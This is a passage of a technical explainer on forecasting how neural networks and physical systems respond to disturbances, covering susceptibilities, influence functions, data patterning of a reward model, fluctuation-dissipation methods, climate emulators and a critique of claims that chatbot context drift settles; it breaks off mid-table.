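A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss $L(w)$ is the average over the training data of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the token that actually comes next. Training ends at weights $w^*$ with a low loss. To get variation, researchers replace this one network with a probability distribution over the networks around it, the local posterior:

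$$p(w)\propto\exp\!\left(-n\beta L(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right).$$

The first term favours weights with low loss, and the second, a Gaussian, favours weights close to $w^*$. Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, unrelated to the penalty weight in the previous section.

The disturbance is a change in the data. If legal text replaces a fraction $h$ of the original mix, the loss becomes $L+h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L(w)$ is the loss on legal text minus the loss on the original data. This multiplies the probability of each $w$ by $e^{-n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)}$, before rescaling. The reweighting identity therefore applies with $f=-n\beta\,\Delta L$, and the average of an observable $\phi$ changes at the rate $-n\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L)$. In *Structural Inference*, Garrett Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility as this rate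 divided by $n\beta$:

$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\left.\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle_h}{dh}\right|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L).$$

The minus sign appears because training lowers the loss. If copies that are bad at legal text tend to have a high $\phi$, training on more legal text should reduce $\phi$.

A network with a single weight shows how this compares with retraining. Let the loss be $\tfrac12aw^2$ on the original data and $\tfrac12a(w-c)^2$ on legal text, so that $a$ is the curvature of the loss and $c$ is the best weight for legal text. Retraining on the mixture moves the best weight from 0 to $hc$, a slope of $c$. Under the local posterior, the weight has variance $1/(n\beta a+\gamma)$, and the forecast slope works out as

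$$c\cdot\frac{n\beta a}{n\beta a+\gamma}.$$

The forecast is exactly right without the Gaussian term but too small with it. The shortfall is greatest where the loss is nearly flat.

### Sampling nearby weights

Nobody can calculate the covariance exactly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The sampler starts at $w^*$ and repeats the step

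$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big)+\text{noise},$$

where $\nabla L_m$ is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of the original data and the noise has variance $\epsilon$ in each weight. The gradient pulls the weights towards a lower loss, the $\gamma$ term pulls them back towards $w^*$, and the noise spreads them out. At each draw, the researcher records the observable and $\Delta L$. The covariance of the two records, with its sign reversed, is the estimate.

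The sampler runs on the unchanged training data, and the legal text enters only in computing $\Delta L$. The jitter in the weights is random and does not favour the change of interest, so the method still predicts the effect of a disturbance that nobody has applied.

### The first experiment

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, court opinions and other text. The network has two layers, each with eight attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, the observable was the rise in loss when only that head's weights varied. The average rise measures how much the head's weights can vary before the network's predictions get worse. Each head required a separate sampling run, with four chains of up to 200 draws.

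They also broke each response down by token, replacing $\Delta L$ with the loss on one token minus the average loss. This gave a response matrix with a row for each token in its context and a column for each head. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of columns that account for most of the variation. The first component explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It had similar loadings on all heads and mostly reflected where words begin and end.

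The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance, but its loadings were positive on every head in the induction circuit and negative on every other head. This circuit is a group of heads that continue repeated sequences. If a rare surname appeared earlier in a document and its first syllable comes up again, the circuit predicts the rest. Earlier researchers had found these heads by other means, including switching heads off. The loadings separated the heads in the same way in all four networks the team trained from different random starting points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation despite the small share of variance.

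The team ran several sanity checks. The susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with either the loss on each token or the change in loss after switching a head off, so they did not duplicate these simpler measurements. One head's response to the token "to" had one sign in ordinary sentences and usually the opposite sign inside typesetting commands. Responses to general web pages were small, as expected, because these pages make up about 18% of the Pile. The averaged token responses should be ten times the responses for whole datasets, because the team used mixtures with 10% new text. The fitted ratio was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96.

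These checks show that the estimates are consistent and contain information about the network. But the team never retrained the network on a different mix of training data, so its forecast of how more legal text would change a head is untested.

### Influence functions

A related method has a longer history and direct tests against retraining. An influence function estimates how an observable would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The classical formula is

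$$\mathrm{IF}(i,\phi)=-\nabla\phi(w^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(w^*),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The gradient of $\ell_i$ gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts the push into a displacement, which is small where the loss curves steeply. The gradient of $\phi$ converts the displacement into a change in the observable.

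Neural networks have many directions in which the loss is flat, so $H$ has no inverse. For large networks, $H$ is also too big to compute. The usual remedies are to add a constant to the curvature and to approximate $H$ in blocks, as EK-FAC does. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with $-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\phi)$ over sampled weights, which is the susceptibility for a disturbance that counts one example more heavily. The paper proves that the two versions agree to leading order. They agree because sampling replaces the inversion of $H$. In the single-weight network without the Gaussian term, for example, the variance of the sampled weight is inversely proportional to the curvature.

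Kreer and colleagues tested the sampled version by retraining networks on altered data and found that it matched the best classical approximations and often beat them. EK-FAC takes a lot of computation to set up, which is worthwhile when there are many questions to answer. Sampling has no such set-up stage and takes less computation for a few questions or for tracing influence between individual tokens, but every draw requires computing the loss on all the examples of interest.

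### Choosing data to produce a response

With a matrix of susceptibilities, a researcher can also ask the reverse question: which change in the data would produce a desired response? If $d\mu=\chi\,dh$ gives the changes in several observables for a set of small changes in the data, then

$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

gives the smallest change in the data that should achieve a target $d\mu$. The symbol $\chi^\dagger$ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which plays the part of an inverse when the matrix is not square. George Wang and Daniel Murfet call this procedure patterning and tested it by retraining in *Patterning*.

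They first targeted the induction circuit in the same 3-million-parameter design. They used the second principal component to select tokens, multiplied those tokens' contributions to the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four new networks at each setting. At 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At 2 and 4, they formed sooner and worked more strongly, and networks trained at 4 often had three induction heads, while unmodified networks typically had one. These results all went in the predicted direction, but the test was fairly easy. The selected tokens largely belonged to repeated sequences, and anyone would expect a network that isn't trained to predict repeats to be bad at predicting them.

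The second experiment is more convincing, because the right data were harder to guess. Small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly: accept a string if its brackets nest properly, or if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rules disagree only on strings such as "))((", which the training data did not include. Theory suggests that, of two rules with equal loss, training favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient, a measure of how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's.

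The researchers measured susceptibilities in 30 existing networks and identified two kinds of string. Both kinds are invalid under either rule, so adding them to the training data does not indicate which rule to use. The researchers generated more of each kind and trained 100 new networks on each of three datasets. They then tested the networks on the omitted strings, where a network using the nesting rule scores near 1 and one using the counting rule scores near 0.

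| Training data | Forecast | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| Extra strings that nest properly except for two closing brackets at the end | Towards counting | 0.004 |
| Extra strings with nearly equal counts | Towards nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, and in the first, all 100 networks learned to count. But the second forecast was wrong about the cause of the shift. It implied that the extra strings would raise the coefficient of the counting rule. When Wang and Murfet measured the coefficients in 15 networks, they had fallen for both rules, and further for nesting. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear forecast. A developer who checked only the final behaviour would not have noticed the error.

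### Debiasing a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues applied the method at a much larger scale, to reduce a reward model's preference for long and heavily formatted answers. The model was based on the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and had learned from 74,508 pairs of answers, each with one marked as preferred. The observables were its losses on three parts of the RM-Bench benchmark. The longer or more formatted answer is the better one in the Easy part and the worse one in the Hard part, while both answers have the same style in the Normal part.

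The target was a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. The weight of training pair $j$ became

$$\rho_j=1+\alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger}d\mu)_j,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then retrained the model five times. Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, accuracy on Easy fell by about as much, and overall accuracy barely moved. A rule based only on length overshot, leaving Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy, and did far more damage on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2. The susceptibilities therefore contained useful information beyond the length of the answers.

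The retraining also reduced accuracy from 96% to 52% on easy safety questions that a model should answer. The three observables could not detect this side effect. The team traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, evidently because they looked like examples of length bias. Restoring their weights to 1 and retraining reversed about two thirds of the drop. A second target, with separate observables for each subject area, avoided most of the drop.

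| Change in accuracy (points) | Three observables | Three, with refusal pairs restored | Fifteen observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | +14.2 | +14.6 | +10.2 |
| Easy safety questions that deserve an answer | −44.1 | −13.3 | −1.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −4.3 |

These results show that susceptibilities can guide a useful intervention on a large model, but they are a weaker test of forecasting. The team chose the first target and its strength after a sweep of alternatives, and used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success. They had also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing. The change was also large, since the linear formula, taken literally, implied shifts in loss about as large as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues accept that the theory supplied only a direction, and they found by experiment that the direction remained useful at this strength.

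Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each target then needed its own retraining. However, the same weights can be reused for related models without new sampling. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

### Networks trained on physical data

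*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) varies a physical quantity, whereas the disturbances described so far were a second dataset or a reweighting of existing examples. One 15-million-parameter network learned to generate 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of occupied squares runs from bottom to top. To make the training data, the team generated grids whose squares were occupied with probability $h$, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.6, and then discarded those with no such path.

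The ordinary susceptibility mainly reflected how well the network fitted sparse and dense grids, so the team isolated the part that came from critical squares, which must be occupied for a path to exist given the squares the network has already seen. This part was positive at every density and largest for sparse grids. The team inferred that the network learns more about paths from sparse grids, and retrained it on data weighted towards either sparse or dense grids. Networks trained on more sparse grids learned to generate tall connected clusters sooner. The loss and the size of its gradient, which take much less computation, did not clearly predict this. The comparison tested only the direction of the effect, not its size.

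For data with no natural parameter, Hitchcock and colleagues create one by multiplying the probability of each example $x$ by $e^{h\psi(x)}$, where $\psi$ is a quantity such as the total collision force among particles. The susceptibility then contains two covariances, one over examples and one over weights:

$$\chi\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(\phi(w),\,\mathrm{Cov}_x(\psi(x),\ell(x,w))\big).$$

Sampling the weights takes most of the computation, so a researcher can try many choices of $\psi$ with little extra. In a network that simulated 64 colliding particles, the susceptibility of the attention heads changed sign just as the network learned to handle collisions. The team did not retrain this network on different data, so the result does not test whether the susceptibility predicts the network's response to such data.

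### From the local posterior to a real training run

A developer retrains one network, and its response may differ from the average response over nearby networks. The assumed link between the two is that ordinary training tends to find the networks the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that this is a hypothesis with some support but no general proof.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* defines the response as what happens when training actually continues after a disturbance. An average over sampled weights involves no repeated continuations, so it can't show how much the outcome would vary between them. The paper's author, Truong Xuan Khanh, measured that variation in small transformers learning to add numbers modulo 97. The disturbance was 200 steps of training with triple the weight decay, which pulls the weights towards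 zero. From each of 114 checkpoints, Truong ran three pairs of continuations, each pair consisting of one run with the disturbance and one without, using the same random numbers.

After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the relevant variance in the response, and random differences between continuations accounted for the rest. The checkpoints' share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000. Perfect knowledge of the checkpoint would therefore have predicted the early response well, but much of the later response depended on chance in training.

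Truong then tried to predict the response from fifteen measurements of each undisturbed checkpoint, such as the spread of its weights and the size of its gradients. Within a training run, these helped to predict which checkpoints would respond more than that run's average. Whether they also helped across runs is unclear. Adding them improved the match between checkpoints with similar responses by 16.1%, but the improvement was at least as large in 30 of 100 placebo tests, which shuffled the extra information between runs. The test could reliably detect only a signal about eight times stronger than the one in the real measurements, so it doesn't rule out a weak one.

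None of this refutes the susceptibility method. Truong disturbed the optimiser instead of the data, used one tiny task, and computed no susceptibilities. The transfer between Gemma models also shows that a data change derived using one network can work on another. Still, Truong's experiment gives a reason to test the method's forecasts over several training runs and at more than one point in time.

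The sampler's settings are also a source of doubt, because $\beta$ and $\gamma$ help define the distribution and there is no established way to choose them. Baker and colleagues used $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$. In the single-weight network, those values would give half the true response at a curvature of 10 and 9% of it at a curvature of 1. For the grids, Hitchcock and colleagues used $n\beta=50$ and $\gamma=0.5$, which would give 99% at a curvature of 1. These percentages are only a guide, because the weights of a real network interact, but they show that the settings can change the relative size of responses as well as their overall scale.

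Even with fixed settings, the sampler may not reach the intended distribution. Its step size introduces a bias that more draws do not remove, and the standard proofs of convergence probably don't cover networks with many flat directions. Hitchcock and colleagues tuned their settings until the loss levelled off and independent chains agreed, but they did not study how the susceptibilities depend on those settings. But Kreer and colleagues found that their scores for predicting retraining stayed stable over a wide range of settings.

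The size of a susceptibility is also hard to interpret because the scale of $h$ is arbitrary, and a dataset that differs greatly from the original can produce a larger susceptibility just because it is further away. A larger susceptibility for legal text than for code therefore does not mean that the network is more sensitive to legal text. To predict how much a behaviour will change, and not only in which direction, a developer would have to calibrate the forecast against at least one real retraining.

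## Reading a response over time from lagged correlations

Covariances over sampled outputs and weights predict where a system will end up after a disturbance, but not how the effect develops over time. Sometimes the timing matters most. If a user suddenly turns hostile, a developer may want to know whether this changes the chatbot's next reply and whether it still affects the tenth. A record of an undisturbed system can contain this information too.

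### The response function

The response function $R(k)$ is the average change in an observable $k$ steps after a small push, divided by the size of the push. A very simple system that has one is

$$x(t+1)=0.8\,x(t)+\text{noise},$$

where the noise has mean zero and is independent of everything that came before. Suppose someone adds $\delta$ to $x$ at time 0. The next value is then higher by $0.8\delta$, the one after by $0.64\delta$, and the third by $0.512\delta$. The noise is the same with or without the push, so it drops out of the comparison, and $R(k)=0.8^k$.

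When the system is left alone, we can compute $C(k)=\langle x(t+k)\,x(t)\rangle$, the average product of two values $k$ steps apart. Multiplying the equation by $x(t)$ and averaging removes the noise term, because the noise is independent of $x(t)$. This leaves $C(1)=0.8\,C(0)$, and repeating the step gives $C(3)=0.512\,C(0)$. The autocorrelation at lag three, $C(3)/C(0)$, is 0.512, which equals the effect of the push after three steps. We can find this effect from the undisturbed record because, as Onsager conjectured, chance fluctuations decay in the same way as deliberate pushes.

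The response function also applies to lasting disturbances, since each one is a series of small pushes. Adding 0.1 at every step eventually raises the average of $x$ by $0.1\times(1+0.8+0.64+\dots)=0.5$.

### Separating cause from correlation

With several variables, $x$ becomes a vector and a matrix $A$ replaces the number 0.8. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the direct effect of variable $j$ on variable $i$ one step later. If $C_{ij}(k)=\langle x_i(t+k)\,x_j(t)\rangle$, the same argument gives $C(k)=A^kC(0)$, so

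$$R(k)=A^k=C(k)\,C(0)^{-1}.$$

The system in which $x$ drives both $y$ and $z$, from Baldovin and colleagues, shows what the inverse of $C(0)$ does. With their coefficients,

$$\begin{aligned}x(t+1)&=0.5\,x(t)+\text{noise},\\ y(t+1)&=0.5\,x(t)+0.5\,y(t)+\text{noise},\\ z(t+1)&=0.5\,x(t)+0.5\,z(t)+\text{noise}.\end{aligned}$$

The correlation between $y$ and the next value of $z$ is 0.29, although pushing $y$ has no effect on $z$. The matrix formula gives exactly zero for this effect. It amounts to regressing the next $z$ on the present $x$, $y$ and $z$ together, and the inverse of $C(0)$ removes the part of the correlation that $x$ accounts for.

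If $y$ also feeds back to $x$ with strength $\varepsilon$, the response of $z$ to $y$ after two steps is $0.5\varepsilon$. In general, the first lag with a non-zero response gives the length of the shortest causal path between two variables.

### The general formula

Few real systems are linear. Sarracino and Vulpiani (2019), in *On the Fluctuation-Dissipation Relation in non-equilibrium and non-Hamiltonian systems*, derive a formula that does not assume linearity, and the derivation is another case of reweighting. Let $\rho(x)$ be the stationary density, which describes how much of its time the undisturbed system spends near each state. If someone pushes the system by $\delta$ at a random moment, the density just afterwards is

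$$\rho(x-\delta)\approx\rho(x)\left[1-\delta\,\frac{d\ln\rho}{dx}\right].$$

The pushed systems thus look like a sample of undisturbed ones with slightly different weights. From then on, every state evolves as it would have anyway, so the later average is a reweighted average over undisturbed runs. With several variables, subtracting the unweighted average and dividing by $\delta$ gives

$$R_{ij}(k)=-\left\langle x_i(t+k)\,\left.\frac{\partial\ln\rho}{\partial x_j}\right|_{x(t)}\right\rangle.$$

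Any other observable can replace $x_i$. The squared deviation from the mean, for example, gives the response of the variance. If $\rho$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then $-d\ln\rho/dx=x/\sigma^2$ and the formula reduces to $C(k)/C(0)$. A Gaussian density in several variables gives $C(k)\,C(0)^{-1}$, even if the dynamics are nonlinear.

The derivation approximates only the initial shift of the density, so the response can stay linear even in a chaotic system. Two almost identical states move apart exponentially in such a system, but the average over many trajectories depends on the density, which changes smoothly. The physicist Nico van Kampen raised this divergence as an objection to linear theory. By his argument, the response of electrons in a conductor could stay linear for one second only in an electric field below $10^{-20}$ volts per metre, yet linear theory works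 at ordinary fields. Chaos still makes the true response harder to measure, because the difference between pushed and unpushed runs becomes noisier with time.

### What each version assumes

The classical fluctuation-dissipation theorem requires detailed balance, which means that the system goes from any state A to any state B as often as from B to A. A film of the system would look statistically the same played backwards. Matter in thermal equilibrium has this property. A system that keeps cycling from A to B to C and back to A lacks it, even if it spends equal time in each state. A conversation probably lacks it too, because answers follow questions.

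Lucente, Baldovin and colleagues stress in *Conceptual and practical approaches for investigating irreversible processes* (2024) that the classical theorem holds only at equilibrium, whereas the general formula does not require equilibrium.

| Version | Response | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Classical theorem | $-\frac{1}{T}\frac{dC(t)}{dt}$, for a small force at temperature $T$ | Detailed balance |
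| Covariance formula | $C(k)\,C(0)^{-1}$ | Gaussian stationary density, or linear dynamics with independent noise |
| General formula | $-\langle x_i(t+k)\,\partial\ln\rho/\partial x_j\rangle$ | Smooth stationary density that is nowhere zero |

All three formulas also assume stationarity. The covariance and general formulas need a record of every relevant variable, but the equilibrium formula needs only the correlations of the variable that the force acts on.

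Sarracino and Vulpiani review an experiment in which researchers suspended a blade among grains in a strongly shaken container. Grains lose energy when they collide, so only constant shaking keeps them moving, and detailed balance fails. When the grains were sparse, the blade's response to a push was still proportional to its velocity autocorrelation. At higher densities this proportionality failed, which Sarracino and Vulpiani attribute to the collective motion of the grains around the blade. The blade's record does not include that motion.

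### Hidden variables and noisy measurements

If a researcher records $y$ and $z$ in the three-variable system but not $x$, the covariance formula implies that a unit push on $y$ raises the next $z$ by 0.079, when the true effect is zero. A longer record would not remove this error.

When Baldovin and colleagues added past values of $y$ and $z$ in their simulation to try to account for the hidden variable, the estimates did not improve and sometimes got worse. Enough past values of one variable can reveal the whole state of a deterministic system, but in a random system new noise enters at every step, so the past never fully determines the hidden variable.

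Lucente and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for Gaussian processes, the record of a single variable is generally compatible with many different responses. They give three systems as an example. In the first, the variable returns to its mean at rate $\lambda$ under random forcing whose memory fades at rate $\mu$. The second swaps the two rates. The third behaves like a mass on a heavily damped spring under forcing with no memory. The table uses $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=2$ and shows values after one unit of time.

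| System | Autocorrelation | Response to a brief unit force |
|---|---|---|
| Return rate 1, forcing memory fades at rate 2 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Return rate 2, forcing memory fades at rate 1 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Damped spring, forcing without memory | 0.60 | 0.23 |

The autocorrelations also agree at all other lags. Because the processes are Gaussian, all other statistics of the three records agree too, so no analysis of the data can distinguish the systems. The simple system with coefficient 0.8 avoids this problem only because we know its noise has no memory.

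Measurement errors bias the estimates even when the record includes every variable. Suppose each recorded value is $x$ plus an independent error with the same variance as $x$. The errors double $C(0)$ but leave $C(1)$ unchanged, so the estimate at lag one falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The estimates at all later lags are also halved, and more data does not remove this bias.

The lag-two correlation is a clue that the true coefficient is not 0.4, because it is 0.32 and a coefficient of 0.4 would give 0.16. A researcher who is confident that the errors are independent can instead use the ratio $C(2)/C(1)$, which is still 0.8. This correction fails if the errors persist from one measurement to the next, which may well happen when an automatic classifier labels a chatbot's replies. A slow drift in the mean has the opposite effect to independent errors, because it adds correlation at every lag and makes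 responses look longer-lived than they are.

Measurement error can bring back confounding even when every relevant variable is recorded. If the researcher records all three variables in the earlier system, but records $x$ with as much error as signal, the formula gives an effect of $y$ on $z$ of 0.042, about half the mistake from leaving $x$ out entirely.

### Tests on systems with a known response

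Researchers usually measure the true response in a simulation by taking many starting states from a long undisturbed run, simulating each with and without a small push, and averaging the differences. Baldovin and colleagues did this for three coupled particles in a nonlinear force field. The covariance formula was accurate when the nonlinearity was weak, and its error remained moderate when the density was far from Gaussian. They explain this by noting that $C(k)\,C(0)^{-1}$ always contains the coefficients of the best linear prediction of the later state from the present one.

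The general formula should do better, but it requires the gradient of $\ln\rho$, which is rarely known. In *Predicting Forced Responses of Probability Distributions via the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem*, Giorgini, Falasca and Souza (2025) learn this gradient from data, using an idea from generative AI models. They add a little random noise to each recorded state, group the noisy points into clusters, and average the added noise within each cluster. Where the density slopes, more of a cluster's points come from the denser side, so the average noise is directed away from that side. Dividing this average by minus the noise variance gives the gradient, and a small neural network interpolates between clusters.

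They tested the method on three simplified climate models.

- In a model with one variable, the exact gradient was known.
- A three-variable model of El Niño had bursts of wind as its fast variable, and the disturbance weakened the damping of these bursts by 20%.
- A six-variable model of the atmosphere switched between flow patterns, and the disturbance was a push on one variable.

In all three models, the learned gradient gave responses close to the true ones for the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and the kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). The Gaussian version predicted the mean well in the one-variable and six-variable models but was clearly wrong about the other quantities. In the El Niño model, it had visible errors even for the mean. Because rare bad outcomes depend on the tails, a developer who cares about them should be wary of the Gaussian version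 even after it has predicted an average correctly.

These results come from long records of complete states. For systems that nobody can disturb, Giorgini and colleagues recommend generating new states from the learned gradient and checking that their distribution matches the data. This check tests the gradient but not whether the record includes every relevant variable. In the example with $x$ missing, a Gaussian fits the joint distribution of $y$ and $z$ perfectly, but the estimated response is still wrong.

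Falasca, Basinski-Ferris and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on a full climate model in *A fluctuation-dissipation theorem perspective on radiative responses to temperature perturbations*. Using only an undisturbed run of the model, they estimated how warming in different parts of the ocean changes the radiation balance at the top of the atmosphere, then checked the estimates against two runs with external forcing.

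Their first difficulty was inverting $C(0)$. When two variables are almost copies of each other, as a reply's word count and token count would be, the data barely separate their effects, and small sampling errors become large errors in the estimated response. The team therefore averaged the data over large regions and added 1% of the largest eigenvalue of $C(0)$ to its diagonal. This stabilises the inverse, but adding too much can hide real correlations.

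The team made two versions of the estimates, one with only the atmosphere's fast response and one that also included the ocean's slower response. Each reconstructed the changes in radiation well in both forced runs. In the tropical Pacific, the fast version showed opposite effects in the west and the east, while the version with the ocean response showed the same sign throughout. Falasca and colleagues regard both as valid because each version defines the feedback differently. But since two different maps gave good reconstructions, correctly forecasting the total effect of a broad disturbance does not confirm each of the local responses that went into it.

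### Short records and rough densities

The general formula requires a smooth density, which some simple systems do not have. *On spurious detection of linear response and misuse of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem* (Gottwald, Wormell and Wouters, 2016) studies the logistic map, $x(t+1)=a\,x(t)\,(1-x(t))$, with $a$ near 3.8. This system is chaotic and has no noise. Its density has infinitely many spikes, and when $a$ changes slightly, the narrowest spikes move fastest. As a result, averages have no well-defined slope as $a$ varies, so there is no linear response.

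A researcher with a short record would not notice that the response is nonlinear. Gottwald and colleagues simulated the map at 20 values of $a$, each larger than the last by about one part in a million, and tested whether the average of $x$ followed a straight line. With 100,000 observations at each value, a straight line fitted acceptably ($p=0.15$). With a million, it was rejected ($p\approx10^{-8}$). Detecting the nonlinearity reliably took more than about 600,000 observations, although 30,000 were enough for an observable tuned to the position of one spike. These simulations changed $a$ directly, so even an experiment that applies real disturbances can give a false impression of linearity.

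Gottwald and colleagues also tried to predict the response from an undisturbed record. To obtain a gradient, they first had to smooth away the spikes in the density, and the predicted slope depended on how much they smoothed. None of the slopes matched the actual change well. In a similar system with a smooth density, the same procedure converged to the right answer as the smoothing decreased. They still expect linear response to hold for large-scale observables of most complex systems, which behave much as if random noise were acting on them. Their results suggest an easy check: repeat an estimate with different amounts of smoothing and different lengths of record, and distrust it if the answer keeps changing.

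### When a model of the record misses the response

A researcher can replace the formula with a neural network trained on the undisturbed record to predict each state from the one before, then disturb the network's starting state and track how its predictions change. Climate scientists call such a network an emulator. Disturbing it takes little computation, and the result is still an observational estimate because the training data contain no deliberate disturbance.

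Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, describes a failure in ACE2, an emulator trained on a reconstruction of past weather. Van Loon and colleagues warmed patches of the sea surface in the emulator and measured the change in radiation, but the results did not quantitatively reproduce the known relationship between sea surface temperature and radiation. Wu and colleagues later fixed the problem for this application.

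To find out why such failures occur, Falasca built emulators of a three-variable system whose true responses were easy to simulate. The record was 10 million steps long, so a shortage of data could not explain any errors. When the record included all three variables, a neural emulator reproduced both the natural variation and the responses of the mean and variance. A linear emulator roughly predicted the mean response but predicted no change in the variance, because a push does not change the variance of a linear system with constant noise.

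Falasca then made two of the variables much faster and trained emulators on the slow one alone. An emulator with constant noise missed the variance response, and its mean returned too slowly after a push. An emulator whose noise depended on the current state matched the slow variable's distribution well, but its mean still returned too slowly, so predicting natural variation well did not guarantee a correct response. The two fast variables left out of training caused these errors because their influence carries over from one step to the next. Averaging the record over every ten steps before training smoothed out much of this influence, and the emulator with state-dependent noise then came close to the true response in both the mean and the variance.

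An emulator can also predict a response roughly correctly when its autocorrelations are poor. Falasca trained a small emulator on 600 years of monthly output from the same climate model as in the 2024 study, using 20 patterns of sea-surface temperature and the global radiation balance. The emulator's autocorrelations did not match the climate model's well. But when Falasca gave it the ocean temperatures from a run with steadily rising carbon dioxide, it predicted a trend in the radiation balance of −0.034 watts per square metre per year, against −0.043 in the climate model. The yearly values from the two had a correlation of 0.70. This result is useful, but the test was limited because the emulator only had to predict the next month's radiation from temperatures that already contained the effect of the disturbance. The emulator's variance responses changed each time Falasca retrained the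 noise component, so the study does not present them.

Falasca proposes using the fluctuation-dissipation formula as a benchmark for emulators of systems that nobody can perturb experimentally. If the formula and the emulator give different estimates of the response, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a variable missing from the record can cause errors in both.

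## Testing whether conversations and agents return to a steady state

Several research groups have applied similar ideas to language models. They record a quantity at every turn of a conversation or step of an agent's work, and look for signs that it returns to a steady level after moving away. If it does, a developer could estimate from ordinary transcripts how long the effect of a disturbance lasts. The main difficulty is that a quantity whose values vary randomly and independently around an average also seems to return after every high value.

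### The claim that drift settles

Chatbots in long conversations often stray from the user's original instructions, which researchers call context drift. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift settles at a level particular to each model, and that a restoring force pulls it back to that level. Many people instead expect drift to keep growing as small errors accumulate.

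At each turn they give the same conversation history to the model under test and to a reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which also receives the user's original goal. They define drift as the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next tokens:

$$D_t=\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t),$$

where $q_t$ comes from the model under test and $p_t$ from the reference.

The tests used two settings. The first is an eight-turn rewriting task in which the model must produce exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, within 100–200 words, while later requests push it towards a conversational style and personal anecdotes. The second is τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines, in which the model under test plays a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard.

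To look for a restoring force, they regress the change from one turn to the next on the current level:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t+\text{noise}.$$

If $b$ is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The expected change is zero at $D^*=-a/b$, which the paper takes as the equilibrium.

The slope $b$ is closely related to the response function, since a fraction $(1+b)^k$ of a brief push remains after $k$ turns. In the system $x(t+1)=0.8\,x(t)+\text{noise}$, the change is $-0.2\,x(t)$ plus noise, so $b=-0.2$. If the slope is between −1 and 0, a disturbance fades gradually. At −1, it is gone by the next turn. Between −2 and −1, the level alternates around its equilibrium as it settles, and below −2 the swings grow.

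### Independent noise gives the same result

Suppose there are no dynamics, and each $D_t$ is a fresh random draw with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Successive values are then uncorrelated, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(D_{t+1}-D_t,\;D_t)=-\sigma^2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(D_{t+1}-D_t)=2\sigma^2.$$

The slope, which is the covariance divided by the variance of $D_t$, is −1. The correlation is $-\sigma^2/(\sigma\cdot\sqrt2\,\sigma)=-1/\sqrt2$, or about −0.71, and $R^2$, the share of variance that the regression explains, is 0.5. The estimated equilibrium is $\mu$. After a high value, the next value is usually lower because most values are lower, not because anything pulls the high value down.

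Medical statisticians know this problem well. In research on stroke recovery, *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* gives −0.71, not 0, as the appropriate null value for the correlation between a patient's first score and the later change when the first and later scores are uncorrelated. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials in which blood-pressure drugs seemed to work best in patients with very high pressure, until a more suitable analysis removed the pattern.

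The table compares the fits that Dongre and colleagues report with what independent noise would give. The standard errors are calculated from the slopes and $R^2$ values, assuming seven points per fit.

| Model and condition | Slope | Standard error | $R^2$ | Rank correlation | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | −1 | – | 0.50 | −0.69 | the average |
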